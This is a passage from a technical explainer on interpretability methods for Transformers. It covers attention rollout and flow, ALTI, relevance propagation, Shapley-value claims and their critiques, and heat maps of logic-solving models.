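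A sink can dominate a heat map even when other tokens matter more. Suppose the output position gives 0.56 of its last-layer attention to position 1. Flow from later tokens cannot pass through position 1, so without the residual correction each of them can score at most 0.44, while the first token can score up to 1.

The bias in rollout grows with depth. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, under a causal mask and without residual connections, each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added, whatever the text means. In the three-token example with even attention, a third layer raises the first token's rollout score from 0.61 to 0.79.

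Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include the residual connection and let the weight $\lambda_\ell$ of the attention part differ between layers. Under some boundedness assumptions, rollout collapses onto the first token as layers accumulate if the sum of the $\lambda_\ell$ is infinite, but not if it is finite. A fixed weight of one half therefore only delays the collapse. They also estimated the $\lambda_\ell$ of real models from the models' internal vectors. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, using these estimates instead of one half reduced the average distance between rollout and measured influence by about 85 percent. However, they compared averages for each position, which doesn't show whether the method picks out the right tokens in a particular input.

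Jin and colleagues found that flow depended almost entirely on token position. In 383 of 384 prompts to Qwen3 models, unnormalised flow ranked the 12 tokens they scored exactly from earliest to latest. In one of these models, a token's flow was exactly the sum of the last-layer capacities from its own position onwards. This sum can only shrink for later tokens, so the ranking is the same for every text. The dependence was weaker in Llama 3.2. Jin and colleagues did not test flow with a positional divisor.

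Their own method, RIFT, scores a token by its single best route. They treat each capacity as an electrical conductance, so its inverse is a resistance. A token's score is the inverse of the smallest total resistance along any of its routes. In the two-layer example with the residual correction, token 1's best route has a resistance of $1/0.2 + 1/0.85 = 6.18$, which gives a score of 0.16. Token 2's has a resistance of $1/0.8 + 1/0.85 = 2.43$, which gives a score of 0.41. With equal capacities, every token has the same score, so RIFT needs no divisor. Its scores also agreed with the effects of replacing tokens better than those of rollout and flow did. But RIFT ignores all other routes by design, which could be a drawback when an answer depends on information that arrives by several routes.

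### Value vectors and ALTI

RIFT, rollout and flow all rely on attention weights and ignore the size of the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the vector that each position adds. For receiving position $i$, the output $y_i$ of the attention step, including the residual connection and the rescaling called layer normalisation, is a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position $j$, plus a constant. They measure the contribution of $j$ by the length of $T_i(x_j)$.

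Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, point out that length ignores direction. Their method, ALTI, checks how close each vector comes to the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. They chose it over Euclidean length because a few entries in these models are so large that their squares would dominate the sum.

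Suppose three positions add the vectors (5, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 2), so the output is (2, 2). By length, the first contributes most and the third least. ALTI gives the first two a contribution of 0 and the third a contribution of 1, because the first two vectors are each further from the output than a vector of zeros is. The first two largely cancel each other, which partly justifies their scores, but together they still supply the 2 in the output's first entry.

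ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices across layers, as rollout does. The residual connection is part of $T_i(x_i)$, so its share is computed from the model's vectors instead of being fixed at one half, as in rollout. ALTI still leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Its scores also measure how much each token contributed to the final vector, regardless of what the model predicts from that vector, so they would be the same whether they were used to explain why the answer was "true" or why it was not "false".

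### Gradients and relevance propagation

Other methods explain a particular answer by starting from its logit, the number the model computes for that answer before softmax turns the logits of all possible outputs into probabilities. The gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the logit would change if that weight rose slightly. If the gradient is near zero, small changes to the weight barely affect the logit, even when the weight is large.

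Relevance propagation divides up the logit itself, working backwards through the network. If a number inside the network is the sum of several contributions, the method divides that number's relevance among them in proportion. For example, if contributions of 6 and −2 add up to 4, and that sum has a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2. Negative scores can mark tokens that counted against the answer, which attention weights cannot do because they are never negative.

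Chefer and colleagues combined gradients, relevance and rollout. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, use the same final step, which replaces each layer's attention matrix with

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)} \odot R^{(\ell,h)})^{+}\big]$$

and multiplies the results across layers. $\nabla A$ holds the gradients for the chosen answer, $R$ the relevance of each attention weight, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. In this version, the scores can differ between "true" and "false". However, discarding negative values removes the evidence that a token counted against the answer. Song and colleagues also restrict the relevance to heads that track grammatical relations or fixed relative positions. Their grammatical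 relations, such as subject and object, have no obvious counterpart in a formula.

Attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and methods differ in how they divide the product's relevance between the two. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. An earlier version of relevance propagation for Transformers treats the weight as a constant and passes all the relevance to the value. A newer version, AttnLRP, gives half to the value and half to the weight, then traces the weight's half back through softmax to the queries and keys.

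The difference could matter for logic problems. Suppose a model uses a variable's name to find a position, then copies a truth value from it. A method that treats the attention weight as a constant credits the copied value, while AttnLRP can also credit the name that directed attention there. However, AttnLRP's equal split is a convention, and its softmax rule does not preserve total relevance exactly.

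Arras and colleagues also cover ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI that divides a logit among the attention and feed-forward blocks. It traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens but not the feed-forward contributions, so part of the logit is not assigned to any token. They left rollout and the original ALTI out of their comparison because earlier studies had found them inferior and neither relates directly to a particular prediction. They excluded Chefer's method because it does not preserve relevance within the attention step and others had observed numerical instability.

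### Generalized Attention Flow

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) keeps the pipe network but changes the capacities, which can be the attention weights averaged over heads, the positive part of their gradients, or the positive part of weight times gradient. The two options that use gradients tie the flow to a particular output. With the third option, a pipe is wide only if the model attended strongly and more attention would have raised that output.

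They also solve for all tokens at once. In the two-layer example without the residual correction, the separate flows of 0.7 and 0.8 add up to 1.5, although the edges into the output can carry only 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. A joint flow makes the tokens share that capacity, but the problem then has many solutions. Token 1 could supply 0.7 and token 2 0.3, or token 1 could supply 0.2 and token 2 0.8. Both are maximum flows, and they rank the tokens in opposite orders. Without a further rule, the scores depend on which solution the software finds.

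Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a logarithmic penalty that rises without limit as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. The penalty keeps flows away from those extremes and makes the solution unique. Their claim that the scores are Shapley values depends on this uniqueness. Uniqueness makes the scores reproducible, but it doesn't show that the model used the tokens in those proportions.

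Tests on sentiment and news classification masked tokens and measured the change in the prediction. The version that multiplies attention weights by their gradients did best in most of these tests. The version using attention weights alone did less well, often trailing gradient-based methods, so much of the improvement seems to come from the gradients. The software supports only encoder models. A decoder version would again have to deal with early tokens having more routes, since neither new capacities nor a unique solution removes that advantage.

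## What mathematical results say about these scores

Others had claimed that plain attention flow scores are Shapley values before Azarkhalili and Libbrecht claimed the same for their own flow scores. Shapley values guarantee, among other things, that a participant who never contributes gets a score of zero, which sounds close to what we want for an irrelevant input.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's question, in 1953, was how a group that earns something together should divide it. A game in his sense has $n$ players and a payoff function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ (any subset of the players), with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. To find the share of player $i$, we let the players join one at a time, note how much the payoff changes when $i$ joins, and average over all $n!$ orders:

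$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $R$. No other rule has all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the payoff of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
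- **Additivity:** if we add two payoff functions together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

For attribution, the players are usually tokens and the shares are their scores. The researcher must still choose the payoff, and Sarpong and Commey describe this as often the most consequential decision in the method, because it requires deciding how to treat absent features. The researcher can replace them with reference values or average over the inputs that agree with the features present. These two options can give different scores when features depend on each other. The choice matters less in the gate datasets because their values are independent.

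Computing exact Shapley values requires the payoff of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ inputs. This is feasible for a row of eight inputs, which has 256 coalitions, but not for a long prompt.

### The claim about attention flow

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) treat the positions in one layer as players. A coalition's payoff is the total flow through the network when only its members may carry flow. They argue that positions in the same layer have no connections to each other, so blocking one does not affect the flow out of the others. Each player would then add its own outflow whenever it joined, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley value, would equal that outflow.

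Metzger and colleagues object that tokens can compete for capacity further along. In their example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Whichever token joins first adds 0.5, and the other adds nothing.

The same happens in the two-layer example from the previous section, where (without the residual correction) the separate flows are 0.7 and 0.8 but the joint flow is only 1.0. What each token adds depends on which one joins first:

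| Order of joining | Token 1 adds | Token 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1, then token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Token 2, then token 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The separate flows are therefore not the Shapley values of this game. They add up to 1.5, which already violates efficiency.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof computes the flow only once, for the whole network, and credits each token with the flow it sends in that solution, which avoids the competition between tokens. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht reject the proof because the joint flow can be divided between the tokens in many ways. Attention rollout's scores of 0.52 and 0.48 are one such division, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that rollout values cannot be Shapley values.

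Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by changing the payoff. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. In the example, the two tokens together now have a payoff of 1.5, more than the network can carry to the output. Each token adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens join the coalition, so its Shapley value equals its own flow, a correspondence that Metzger and colleagues themselves call trivial.

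The result is trivial because the construction works for any list of numbers. For example, if we score each token by its number of letters and define a coalition's payoff as its total number of letters, the scores are Shapley values and have all four properties. Raw attention weights are Shapley values by the same construction, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposition that no game has unequal attention weights as its Shapley values is false as stated. Their proof excludes only a game in which the payoff is the attention that a coalition's members give, whereas the scores are the attention they receive.

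Later work has the same limitation. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the flow unique, but their payoff is again a sum of outflows. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, cite the 2021 claim as established and propose their own attention games. In one of these, each entry linking the classification token to a token is an attention weight times the positive part of its gradient, averaged over layers and heads. The payoff is the sum of the entries for the coalition's tokens, so each token's Shapley value is just its entry.

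None of these games uses the model's output as the payoff, although some include gradients that carry information about it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that total flow reflects the model's confidence, but not whether the model is correct. However, the weights into each position sum to 1, so the joint flow from all tokens to a single output position is always 1, whether the model is confident or guessing.

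### Null players and irrelevant inputs

In a flow game, a null player is a token from which no flow can reach the output. Softmax gives every visible position a positive weight, so no token in an encoder is a null player. Even the low-scoring tokens for $a$ in $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ are not null players, so the null player property guarantees nothing about a low score.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw a stronger conclusion from the property, inferring that if a token has no flow from some layer onwards, the model had already extracted all of the token's information about the label. But the property concerns flow, and a token with no flow may never have had any information about the label.

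A game based on the output comes closer to logical relevance. In one such game, the payoff of $S$ is the average output when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary freely, minus the average when all inputs vary. For true-or-false inputs, a null player in this game is an input that the function ignores everywhere. The proof starts with all the other inputs fixed at their actual values, where changing the null player has no effect. When one other input varies, the null player's average effect is still zero. Its effect is already zero at that input's actual value, so it must also be zero at the other value. Repeating this step covers every combination.

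The value of $a$ in $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ meets this condition. But an input can be irrelevant without meeting it, because relevance depends on the inputs' actual values. For example, $x_2$ is irrelevant in an OR gate with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The average output is 0.75 if we know neither value, 1 if we know only $x_1$, 0.5 if we know only $x_2$, and 1 if we know both. Learning $x_2$ changes this average by −0.25 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is −0.125. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.375. The negative score is reasonable because someone who learns that $x_2$ is 0 before learning $x_1$ should think "true" less likely.

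### When an irrelevant input scores highest

In the OR example, the relevant input still has the higher score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a case where it does not. The function has four inputs and outputs 1 only if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. In the gate datasets' terms, it is an AND of "not $x_1$" with a three-input XOR.

For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set is $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, because when all three are 0, the output is 0 whatever $x_1$ is. Yet $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0.172, while the other three have −0.120 each. When nothing else is known, learning that $x_1$ is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. This happens in many of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, even though $x_1$ does not affect the output once the other values are known.

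Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four true-or-false variables on all 16 possible inputs. The table uses their counts to give the share of functions, and the share of function-input pairs, with at least one mismatch.

| Mismatch | Share of functions | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
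| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| A relevant input has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest absolute score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The worst mismatch is rare, but a wrong ranking in one combination out of ten is a serious problem for a method meant to separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* showed earlier that such mismatches exist, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

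Marques-Silva and Huang reject the possible defence that readers can tell what is going on from the signs of the scores. In the four-input example, the defence would be that $x_1$, the only input with a positive score, pushes towards an output that did not occur. They object that $x_1$ can neither secure the output of 0 nor change it. The signs also do not help in the 1.1 percent of combinations where both scores have the same sign.

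A better defence, which follows from Sarpong and Commey's point that every attribution rests on assumptions, is that the scores measure something other than logical relevance. With average output as the payoff, a Shapley value describes how an input shifts the expected output while other inputs are still unknown. That can be worth knowing, but a user who reads it as logical relevance will sometimes be wrong.

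Changing the payoff removes the conflict without changing the averaging formula. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore go too far in calling Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", if they mean the formula itself. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if $S$ is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant input cannot turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one, since every sufficient set contains a minimal one without that input. It is therefore a null player and scores zero. A relevant input completes at least one minimal sufficient set, so its score is positive. With this payoff, $x_1$ in the four-input example gets 0 and the others get one third each. In an OR gate with two true inputs, each gets one half.

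With this payoff, "null player" does mean "irrelevant input". But to use it, we have to know which sets of inputs are sufficient, and if we knew that, we could list the relevant inputs directly. The scores would also describe the function the model computes rather than the steps it takes. Attention flow uses neither this payoff nor the average output, so we can't tell from the guarantee or the counterexamples how well it ranks the inputs of a gate.

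### Different weights, same output

A game with a fixed payoff has only one set of Shapley values. Attention weights are not unique in this way, which was part of an earlier dispute about whether they explain anything. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's summary, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that the weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, and that different explanations can lead to the same outcome. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) countered that attention weights still have some use as explanations.

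Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 0 and 2. The weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give a weighted sum of 1, and so do (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Token 1 ranks first by weight in the first set and last in the second.

Finding different weights that give the same head output takes more tokens when the value vectors are longer, because there are more numbers to match. If the vectors have $d$ entries, such weights always exist once there are at least $d + 2$ tokens. In the original Transformer, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, so 66 tokens are enough. A formula with eight tokens may have only one set of weights that gives a particular head output, but many different head outputs can still lead to the same final answer.

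In logic problems, we should expect that different attention weights can sometimes give the same answer. When both inputs of an OR gate are true, for example, either one is enough to determine the output. We therefore cannot infer from a correct answer which attention weights produced it, although the model may still have used the weights it computed.

### One number per token

An additive model has an output of the form $b + \sum_i w(t_i)$, where $w(t_i)$ is a fixed weight for token $t_i$. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Transformer without position vectors cannot compute such a function for inputs of every length up to some maximum, unless the function is constant or depends on the first token alone. Readers treat a model as additive when they add up the token scores in a heat map, or expect the output to fall by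 a token's score when that token is removed.

The proof uses an input that repeats a single token. All the value vectors are equal and the attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted average is the same vector whether the token appears once or ten times. Each later layer also receives identical vectors, so the output is the same for any number of copies, whereas in an additive model each added copy would have to change it.

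Real models do have position vectors, which could in principle reveal the sequence's length. Leemann and colleagues argue that the feed-forward block would then have to undo the effect of softmax for every possible sequence, which they consider infeasible for networks of reasonable size. They tested this by training unmodified Transformers on artificial data in which each of ten words had a fixed weight. When they repeated the word "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant, and extra layers did not help. Simple fully connected networks learned the additive relation well.

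The theorem has limited relevance to logic gates because it compares inputs of different lengths, and every row in a gate dataset has the same length. A head that attends equally to eight inputs computes their average, and multiplying that by eight gives their sum, so additive functions pose no difficulty. Formulas and lists of rules do vary in length, but they also depend on word order, and an encoder without position vectors could not distinguish "if happy, then kind" from "if kind, then happy".

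Fixed additive scores cannot exactly reproduce some logical functions, such as OR, whatever the model's architecture. An OR gate outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the effects were additive, the output for (1, 1) would be 2, but the gate outputs 1. The scores might still rank the inputs correctly.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. Their model, SLALOM, predicts the log odds of a classification, which is the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's:

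$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

In SLALOM, a token can have a strong value but little importance, which means it determines the output when it is the only token but has little effect when others are present. In tests that removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70 percent less error than the closest competing method. The texts were reviews, though, and SLALOM has a limitation that matters more for logical reasoning.

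### What one head can compute

SLALOM has the same form as a single attention head with a fixed query and a linear readout. Such a head can compute AND and OR, but not XOR.

Suppose the query comes from an extra token that is the same for every input. The readout takes a weighted sum of the entries in the head's output, adds a constant $b$, and answers "true" if the result is positive. For AND and OR with two inputs, the head can attend equally to both and use their truth values (0 or 1) as the attention values. Its output is then 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many inputs are true. A threshold of 0.25 gives OR, and 0.75 gives AND.

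To see why XOR is impossible, let $w_i(x_i)$ be the exponential of the attention score for input $i$, and $u_i(x_i)$ the contribution of its value vector to the readout. The result is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = b + \frac{w_1(x_1)u_1(x_1) + w_2(x_2)u_2(x_2)}{w_1(x_1) + w_2(x_2)}$$

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it does not change the sign. This leaves a sum $G(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, where $g_i(x_i) = w_i(x_i)(u_i(x_i) + b)$. If the head also attends to the extra token, that only adds a constant. Any sum of this form satisfies

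$$G(0,1) + G(1,0) = G(0,0) + G(1,1)$$

XOR requires both terms on the left to be positive and neither term on the right to be positive, which is a contradiction. Setting all the other inputs to 0 gives the same contradiction for longer rows.

A full Transformer does not have this limit. If the query comes from one of the inputs, the attention weights can depend on both values together. Position 2 can attend mostly to position 1 when the two values differ and mostly to itself when they agree, and the readout only has to detect which position received more attention. Or the head can average the inputs as before, and a feed-forward block can check whether the average is 0.5.

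In the XOR version with the feed-forward block, the attention weights are 0.5 and 0.5 for every input, as in the heads for AND and OR. The three gates differ only in what happens after attention, so a heat map made from attention alone would look the same for all three. Equal scores match the logic of a two-input XOR, because both inputs always matter, but not that of an OR gate with the input (1, 0), where only the first input is relevant. A different head could compute the same OR while giving 95 percent of its attention to the true input, and its scores would then nearly match the logic.

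## Heat maps on satisfiability and temporal-logic formulas

Two of the models that Metzger and colleagues analysed with attention flow solve logic problems. One finds satisfying assignments, and the other writes traces for temporal-logic formulas. The researchers published heat maps for two formulas from each task and compared the maps by eye with what the formulas mean.

### The models and their training

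Both models have four encoder layers and four decoder layers, with four attention heads per layer. Metzger and colleagues took the temporal-logic model from Hahn and colleagues and trained the satisfiability model themselves in a similar way.

For propositional logic, Hahn and colleagues generated a million random formulas with up to five variables and had a conventional solver produce one answer for each. The answers are strings such as "a0b1c0", which makes $a$ false, $b$ true and $c$ false, and omits the free variables $d$ and $e$. Similarly, in a trace, the symbol 1 (for "true") marks a step where anything may happen. Models trained on these answers therefore learn to leave out whatever doesn't matter. If such a model answers "b1" to $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$, the answer alone shows that it treats the value of $a$ as free. A heat map might also show whether the model used the tokens for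 $a$ to reach that answer.

As with traces, a correct assignment need not match the solver's. A propositional model with six layers and six heads gave a correct assignment for 96.5 percent of test formulas, but only 58.1 percent of its answers matched the solver's. For $b \lor \neg(a \land d)$, the solver made $a$ false, while the model made $d$ false, which also satisfies the formula. On random temporal formulas, three-layer models with four heads wrote correct traces for 97.1 percent of formulas, and five-layer models with four heads did so for up to 97.9 percent. The four-layer models behind the heat maps are probably about as accurate, but Hahn and colleagues list no model of that size, and Metzger and colleagues report no accuracy for theirs.

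### A contradiction in brackets

Metzger and colleagues gave the satisfiability model $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ and the same formula with its two sides swapped, $(a \land \neg a) \lor b$. In both heat maps, the two tokens for $a$ had much less flow than the token for $b$. They concluded that flow shows the bracketed part to be unimportant wherever it appears.

Reversing the formula was a good check because the token for $b$ comes first in one version and last in the other. A score that simply favoured early tokens would have failed on one of them. This bias was a real possibility because first tokens receive so much flow in decoder-only models.

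The rest of the design is weaker. The heat maps cover only two formulas, and there is no aggregate score over a larger set. If the flows of the three variable tokens fell in random order, $b$ would still come first in both heat maps one time in nine. Metzger and colleagues did not compare the results with an untrained model, which would show how much of the pattern comes from the layout of the formula and the network. They also did not remove any tokens to see whether the answer changed, although Abnar and Zuidema had compared flow with the effects of removing tokens when they introduced the method.

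The two variables also differ in more than relevance, since in both versions $a$ appears twice inside the brackets and $b$ appears once outside them. If a model gave equal attention to each variable, the two tokens for $a$ would split the amount that the single token for $b$ receives. The formula is also so short that it may have appeared in the training data, and the model may have memorised the answer.

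Low flow can even arise before the model could have recognised the contradiction. All of a token's flow passes through the first encoder layer, so without the residual correction, its score can't exceed the total attention it receives from all positions in that layer. At that stage, each position contains only its own token and position vectors, and the model computes attention by comparing positions in pairs. If $a$ received little attention there, its flow would be low whatever the later layers did. Early attention may also serve a different purpose. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) analyses the circuit of a satisfiability model in which the first layer's attention works as a parser that groups the variables of each clause.

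### Two strategies and a control

Even if the scores are faithful and the model makes little use of $a$, it could have reached its answer in two ways. It may have detected that $a \land \neg a$ is never true, which leaves only $b$, or it may have set $b$ to true because that is enough, without evaluating the rest.

The flow scores for $a$ could be low even if the model recognises the contradiction, which requires reading both tokens. An early layer could combine the tokens and store the result at one position, and later layers could then give that position little attention. This could limit the flow from $a$, because flow depends on the narrowest stage of the route.

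A simple control would be $b \lor (a \land c)$, which Metzger and colleagues did not test. The bracketed part can be true, so there is no contradiction to recognise, but making $b$ true still satisfies the formula. If the flow from $a$ remained low, the original heat maps would be no evidence that the model had recognised a contradiction. The comparison should include only cases where the model answers "b1", because $a$ would matter if it answered "a1c1".

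Two more formulas would help test the other differences between $a$ and $b$. In $b \lor (a \land a)$, $a$ still appears twice, but there is no contradiction. In $b \land (a \land c)$, the brackets remain, but all three variables have to be true. The table shows how much flow we would expect from $a$ compared with $b$ under each explanation.

| Explanation for low flow from $a$ | $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ | $b \lor (a \land c)$ | $b \lor (a \land a)$ | $b \land (a \land c)$ |
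|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the contradiction | low | higher | higher | higher |
| The model stops once $b$ is enough | low | low | low | higher |
| Repeated variables share attention | low | higher | low | higher |
| Tokens in brackets get less attention | low | low | low | low |

The original formula can't distinguish between these explanations because they all predict the same result for it. Several of them may be true at once, so a better test would use many formulas of each kind, with the variable names exchanged.

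### Conjuncts and time steps

The temporal-logic heat maps make a more detailed claim, because they link parts of the formula to parts of the answer. For $\bigcirc(a \land \bigcirc \neg a)$, the model correctly wrote

$$1;\ a;\ \neg a;\ \{1\}$$

Semicolons separate the steps, and curly brackets enclose the loop. The outer circle ("next") moves everything in the brackets to step two, and the inner circle moves $\neg a$ on to step three.

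Metzger and colleagues computed the flow for individual heads and showed the results for two. One head focused on $\bigcirc \neg a$ and on the third step of the trace, where $a$ must be false. The other focused on the first $a$ and on the second step, where $a$ must be true. Each head appears to handle one conjunct (a part joined by "and") and the step it constrains.

The pairing is logically correct but incomplete. Without the outer circle, $\neg a$ would apply to step two instead of step three, so the third step depends on a token outside the part that the head is said to follow.

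Their other example uses the "until" operator. The formula $\varphi_1\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ holds at some step and that $\varphi_1$ holds at every step before it. For

$$(a\ \mathcal{U}\ b) \land (1\ \mathcal{U}\ a)$$

the model wrote $a \land b;\ \{1\}$. The second conjunct only requires $a$ to be true at some point, since 1 is always true. With both variables true at step one, both conjuncts hold immediately. In this case, one head focused on the until operators and another on the variables.

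The heads therefore seem to specialise by conjunct in one example and by token type in the other. A head might have a single task that fits both descriptions, but Metzger and colleagues don't propose one. With four heads to choose from and no advance prediction, it is fairly easy to find two whose heat maps suggest a neat specialisation.

Heat maps of this kind also have to be judged against the trace that the model wrote, since a different correct trace may make different tokens relevant. Hahn and colleagues, who had already published pictures of raw attention, give a good example:

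$$(b\ \mathcal{U}\ a) \land (a\ \mathcal{U}\ \neg a)$$

The solver made $a$ false and $b$ true at step one, then $a$ true at step two. Because $a$ was false at step one, $b$ had to be true there. The model made $a$ true at step one and false at step two, which satisfies the first conjunct immediately, so $b$ can take either value at every step. A high score for $b$ would fit the solver's trace but not the model's.

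### Following one head through the layers

Single-head flow links heads with the same number in successive layers, although the model mixes the outputs of all heads after each layer. Metzger and colleagues warn that a head's task can therefore change between layers, but they say that heads tend to keep their tasks in practice and that the results were easy to interpret.

The architecture gives no reason to expect heads with the same number in different layers to share a task. Swapping the numbers of two heads in one layer, along with the corresponding parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, leaves the model's function unchanged but can change the single-head flows.

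Take a decoder with two tokens, two layers and no residual correction, where position 2 is the output. Position 1 can attend only to itself. The weights that position 2 gives are as follows:

| Layer and head | To position 1 | To position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For head 2, token 1 has a flow of $\min(1, 0.5) + \min(0.1, 0.5) = 0.6$, and token 2 has $\min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5$. Swapping the numbering of the two heads in layer 2 does not change the model, but it gives token 1 a flow of $\min(1, 0.1) + \min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.2$ and token 2 a flow of $\min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9$, which reverses their ranking.

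Training normally starts with every head's weights drawn at random from the same distribution, so head 2 in one layer is no more likely to build on head 2 in the previous layer than on any other head there. Choosing one head from each of the four encoder layers gives $4^4 = 256$ combinations, and single-head flow considers only the four with matching numbers. The temporal-logic heat maps may still show something real, for instance if one head in a single layer determines most of the pattern. In that case, plotting that layer alone would be clearer and would avoid assuming that heads with the same number are connected.

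Even a head that consistently attends to one conjunct may reveal little about the model's method. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues that examining individual components may be misleading, because Transformers that process sequences of balanced brackets almost perfectly can have very different attention patterns. It adds that the solutions are sensitive to details such as how the model encodes position. It does not reject attempts to work out a trained model's mechanism from several components together.

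### What Metzger and colleagues claim

Metzger and colleagues describe attention flow as the largest but not the only factor in the model's next token, and they don't measure its share. The flow network leaves out feed-forward blocks, so if one of those blocks did the decisive step of recognising the contradiction in the satisfiability model, the heat map would not show it.

They also say that flow values have no absolute meaning and can be compared only between tokens in the same layer of the same model. A comparison with an untrained model would therefore have to use the ranking of $a$ and $b$ rather than the size of their flows. They present the method as an addition to other interpretability tools. The heat maps support this modest claim better than they support the statement that flow "detects" unimportant tokens. The maps can suggest what a model might be doing, which other methods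 can then test.

### Later work on formulas

No published study seems to have repeated these heat maps on a large set of formulas, but later studies have used attention to interpret other models that take logic as input, including robot controllers.

*Exploiting Transformer in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Kan, 2022) presents T2TL, a system in which a Transformer reads a robot's instructions in temporal logic. One instruction is to visit a black zone and then a white zone while avoiding red and yellow ones. After each step, the system rewrites the instruction so that only the unfinished part remains. The researchers use the attention weights to help interpret the robot's motion.

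A later system, HyTL, applies the approach to robot arms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Hybrid Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Manipulation*, criticise an earlier method for adding up the weights of all heads and ignoring gradients. They use a score called AttCAT instead, which takes gradients into account. In their main example, the robot has to grasp a peg, reach a hole and insert the peg:

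$$\Diamond(\text{grasped} \land \Diamond(\text{reached} \land \Diamond\,\text{inserted}))$$

The diamond means "eventually". Once the robot has grasped the peg, $\Diamond(\text{reached} \land \Diamond\,\text{inserted})$ remains. The next goal is always the first one left in the formula, so a score that was always highest for the first goal would look right at every stage. Reordering the goals would help here, as it did for the satisfiability model. For example, $\Diamond(\Diamond(\Diamond\,\text{inserted} \land \text{reached}) \land \text{grasped})$ means the same as the original instruction but puts the next goal last.

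In *SATformer*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022) report aggregate figures instead of single heat maps. Their model predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. The formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. A separate network turns each clause into a vector, and the Transformer attends from clause to clause.

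The training set has 10,000 satisfiable and 10,000 unsatisfiable formulas. The model also learns to predict which clauses belong to the minimal unsatisfiable core, the smallest contradictory group of clauses. In one example with nine clauses, this core is $x_2$, $\neg x_1$ and $x_1 \lor \neg x_2$.

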